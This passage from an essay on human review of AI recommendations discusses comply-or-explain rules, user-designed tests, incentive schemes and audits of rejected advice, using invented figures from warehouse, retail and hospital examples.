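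Reviewers can satisfy any rule that requires written reasons by using stock phrases, as doctors do when they dismiss drug alerts with "Will monitor". A form would make this harder if it asked for a specific fact that someone else can check, such as "The patient has a dialysis catheter", rather than accepting "clinical judgment". If colleagues can read the reasons, a doctor may also write what the department likes to hear.

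### Explaining a refusal to an independent body

Written reasons have less effect when their only reader shares the reviewer's interests. Under a "comply or explain" rule, an organization would have to act on a recommendation or justify its refusal to someone outside the chain of command, such as a regulator or a hospital's safety board. The warehouse managers might then find it harder to reject a contamination warning just because it would embarrass them.

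Green proposes something similar at an earlier stage. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice in a written report, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the report. The proposal puts responsibility back on the agency's leaders, but public approval depends partly on how palatable the algorithm is. Boston's parents used their influence to stop the new school start times, and some of their objections were not about whether the schedule was correct. A public agency has good reason to let citizens decide its goals, but they may be less well placed to judge whether an algorithm serves those goals.

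A comply-or-explain rule would be practical only if it covered a small share of advice, such as warnings about serious dangers. The political reviewer rejected 560 recommendations, more than most boards could examine properly. Only 40 of these were correct warnings about serious dangers, so even with some false warnings added, the board could manage the number of explanations.

Somebody must then decide which warnings are serious, and people will try to influence that decision. Managers may argue that a contaminated batch is a minor quality issue, while an AI system may rate nearly everything as critical. The organization could also formally accept a warning but respond with only a training session, so the board would need to check months later what had changed. If the executives who receive the warnings also appoint the board, it may not question them closely.

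Brief explanations take little effort to give. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation for release, and they still did so often. A board that never questions explanations would probably not prevent many refusals either. But a board that always sided with the AI would be worse, since organizations would act on false warnings to avoid an argument.

### Letting users help design the test

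People may accept a recommendation more readily if they have helped to test the system behind it. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that at one retailer, the staff who decide how many shoes to send to each store helped design a comparison between their existing tool and a new AI tool. Duke asked the makers of its older sepsis tool to help plan a test of the new one. This reassures the staff and also brings in people who know where a system is likely to fail.

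According to the article, users who choose what to test will pick the hardest parts of their work. Hard cases are worth testing, but they can give the wrong impression of the tool as a whole. The invented figures below describe a warehouse where 80% of orders are routine.

| | Routine orders | Difficult orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes the right choice | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Staff make the right choice | 80% | 70% | 78% |

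The staff would do better than the AI on a test of only difficult orders, but worse on a test of average orders. The best arrangement is to give the AI the routine orders and the staff the difficult ones, which would make 86% of choices right overall, but neither test alone would show this. The staff could choose half of the test cases, and the company could draw the rest at random and report the two sets of results separately.

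### Sharing the gains

People have less reason to resist good advice if they receive part of what it saves, as the payments to workers in Sialkot showed. An organization can also move the extra work to those who will benefit. The developers of Duke's kidney disease tool needed help reconciling medical records with insurance claims. They got it from kidney specialists, who stood to gain most from the tool, and spared the primary care doctors who would have to use it. Such changes often need support from senior managers, because the department that wants a tool seldom controls how another department's staff are paid or assessed.

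Rewards can easily create a new bias. Suppose a stock transfer has a 40% chance of saving $300 and a 60% chance of losing $400, for an average loss of $120. A manager who earns $20 for each accepted transfer still profits by accepting it. So does a manager who receives 10% of any savings but pays nothing toward losses, because the average reward is $12. A manager who takes 10% of both savings and losses has a financial reason to refuse, because accepting would cost them $12 on average.

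Few employees would agree to lose pay over a forecast they did not make. The company could instead add up a region's savings and losses over a year and pay a bonus only if the total is positive. This keeps most of the incentive to refuse bad advice, though the incentive weakens once the year is certain to end in a loss. Other regions may also exaggerate how much a recommendation costs them to claim a payment.

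### Auditing rejected advice

An organization can check for political selection by auditing the advice its reviewers rejected. The table shows what it would find if it audited all 560 of the political reviewer's rejections.

| | Unwelcome advice | Welcome advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations received | 500 | 500 |
| Rejected | 415 | 145 |
| Correct, out of those rejected | 280 (67%) | 70 (48%) |

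A reviewer who held all advice to the same standard would usually reject the recommendations with the weakest evidence, whoever liked them. Here, rejected unwelcome advice was right much more often than rejected welcome advice, which suggests that unwelcome advice had to meet a higher standard. This gap is also easier to detect than the 3.5-percentage-point gap among accepted recommendations. If the auditors checked 100 randomly chosen rejections of each kind, they would expect a gap of about 19 points, with a margin of error of roughly 13.

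The auditors need to decide which recommendations count as unwelcome before they know which were correct. Otherwise managers could argue afterward that they had never minded the ones they wrongly rejected. The auditors could simply count a recommendation as unwelcome if it would take money, staff or decisions away from the reviewer's department.

The main difficulty is that nobody sees what would have happened if the organization had followed the advice. A retailer can sometimes infer this from later sales, but a company that kept its regional ordering cannot observe how the central desk would have worked. There are several partial solutions:

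- The organization can carry out a random sample of the rejected recommendations, provided that they are cheap and easy to reverse.
- Outside experts can judge the old recommendations without knowing who stood to gain or what the reviewer decided, although they may lack local knowledge.
- Managers can add test cases with known answers to the reviewers' ordinary work, half of them welcome and half unwelcome. Reviewers should know that this happens, and the software must stop anyone from acting on a false case.

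Averages can also suggest a double standard where there is none. A reviewer might reject every recommendation with less than a 70% chance of being correct, whoever it suits. Suppose all the unwelcome advice this reviewer rejects has a 67% chance of being correct, while half of the rejected welcome advice has a 67% chance and the other half has a 29% chance. An audit would find that 67% of the rejected unwelcome advice and 48% of the rejected welcome advice was correct, as in the table, even though the reviewer applied the same rule to both. The gap would come from very poor proposals that happened to be welcome.

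Scoring AI recommendations for correctness separately from the decision to implement them would help auditors detect political filtering. Auditors could compare recommendations with similar scores and check whether reviewers still rejected the politically unwelcome ones more often. If they did, lower quality could not explain the difference, though auditors would still need to confirm that the scores were fair.

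An audit of rejections also misses the 75 wrong recommendations that the political reviewer accepted because they were welcome. Finding those requires a sample of accepted advice, which is easier to check because the organization can see what happened after it followed the advice.

### Measures that work against each other

Audits, written reasons and first judgments all produce records of what each reviewer did. Investigators need such records after an accident, and the law will sometimes require them. Article 12 of the AI Act, for example, requires systems that identify people remotely to log who verified each match. But reviewers may change their decisions to protect their reputations if they know their managers can see how often they follow the AI.

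Promising that managers will use the records fairly may not be enough, since telling Almog's workers that only accuracy would count did not reassure them. A hospital would therefore do better to keep each doctor's figures from supervisors. It could store named records with a separate safety office, which would open them only after serious harm or when a doctor's results were unusually poor. Supervisors would see patient outcomes and the department's average use of the AI. Each doctor could still receive a private email comparing them with their peers.

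A second conflict is between reviewers' knowledge and their independence. The people who know most about the work often have the most to lose from a recommendation, while an outsider with nothing at stake may miss an obvious fault. One compromise is to let the affected staff submit objections that others can check, and have an outsider use them to judge whether the recommendation is correct.

These measures also take time that reviewers could spend checking the advice. If forms took up half of the 30 minutes that the reviewer in the earlier example had for a check, the weight of the first impression would rise from 25% to 40%, and the reviewer would depend more on who had made the proposal. An organization with few reviewers should therefore use the full procedure only for serious warnings and for changes that would be hard to reverse, and check random samples of the rest.
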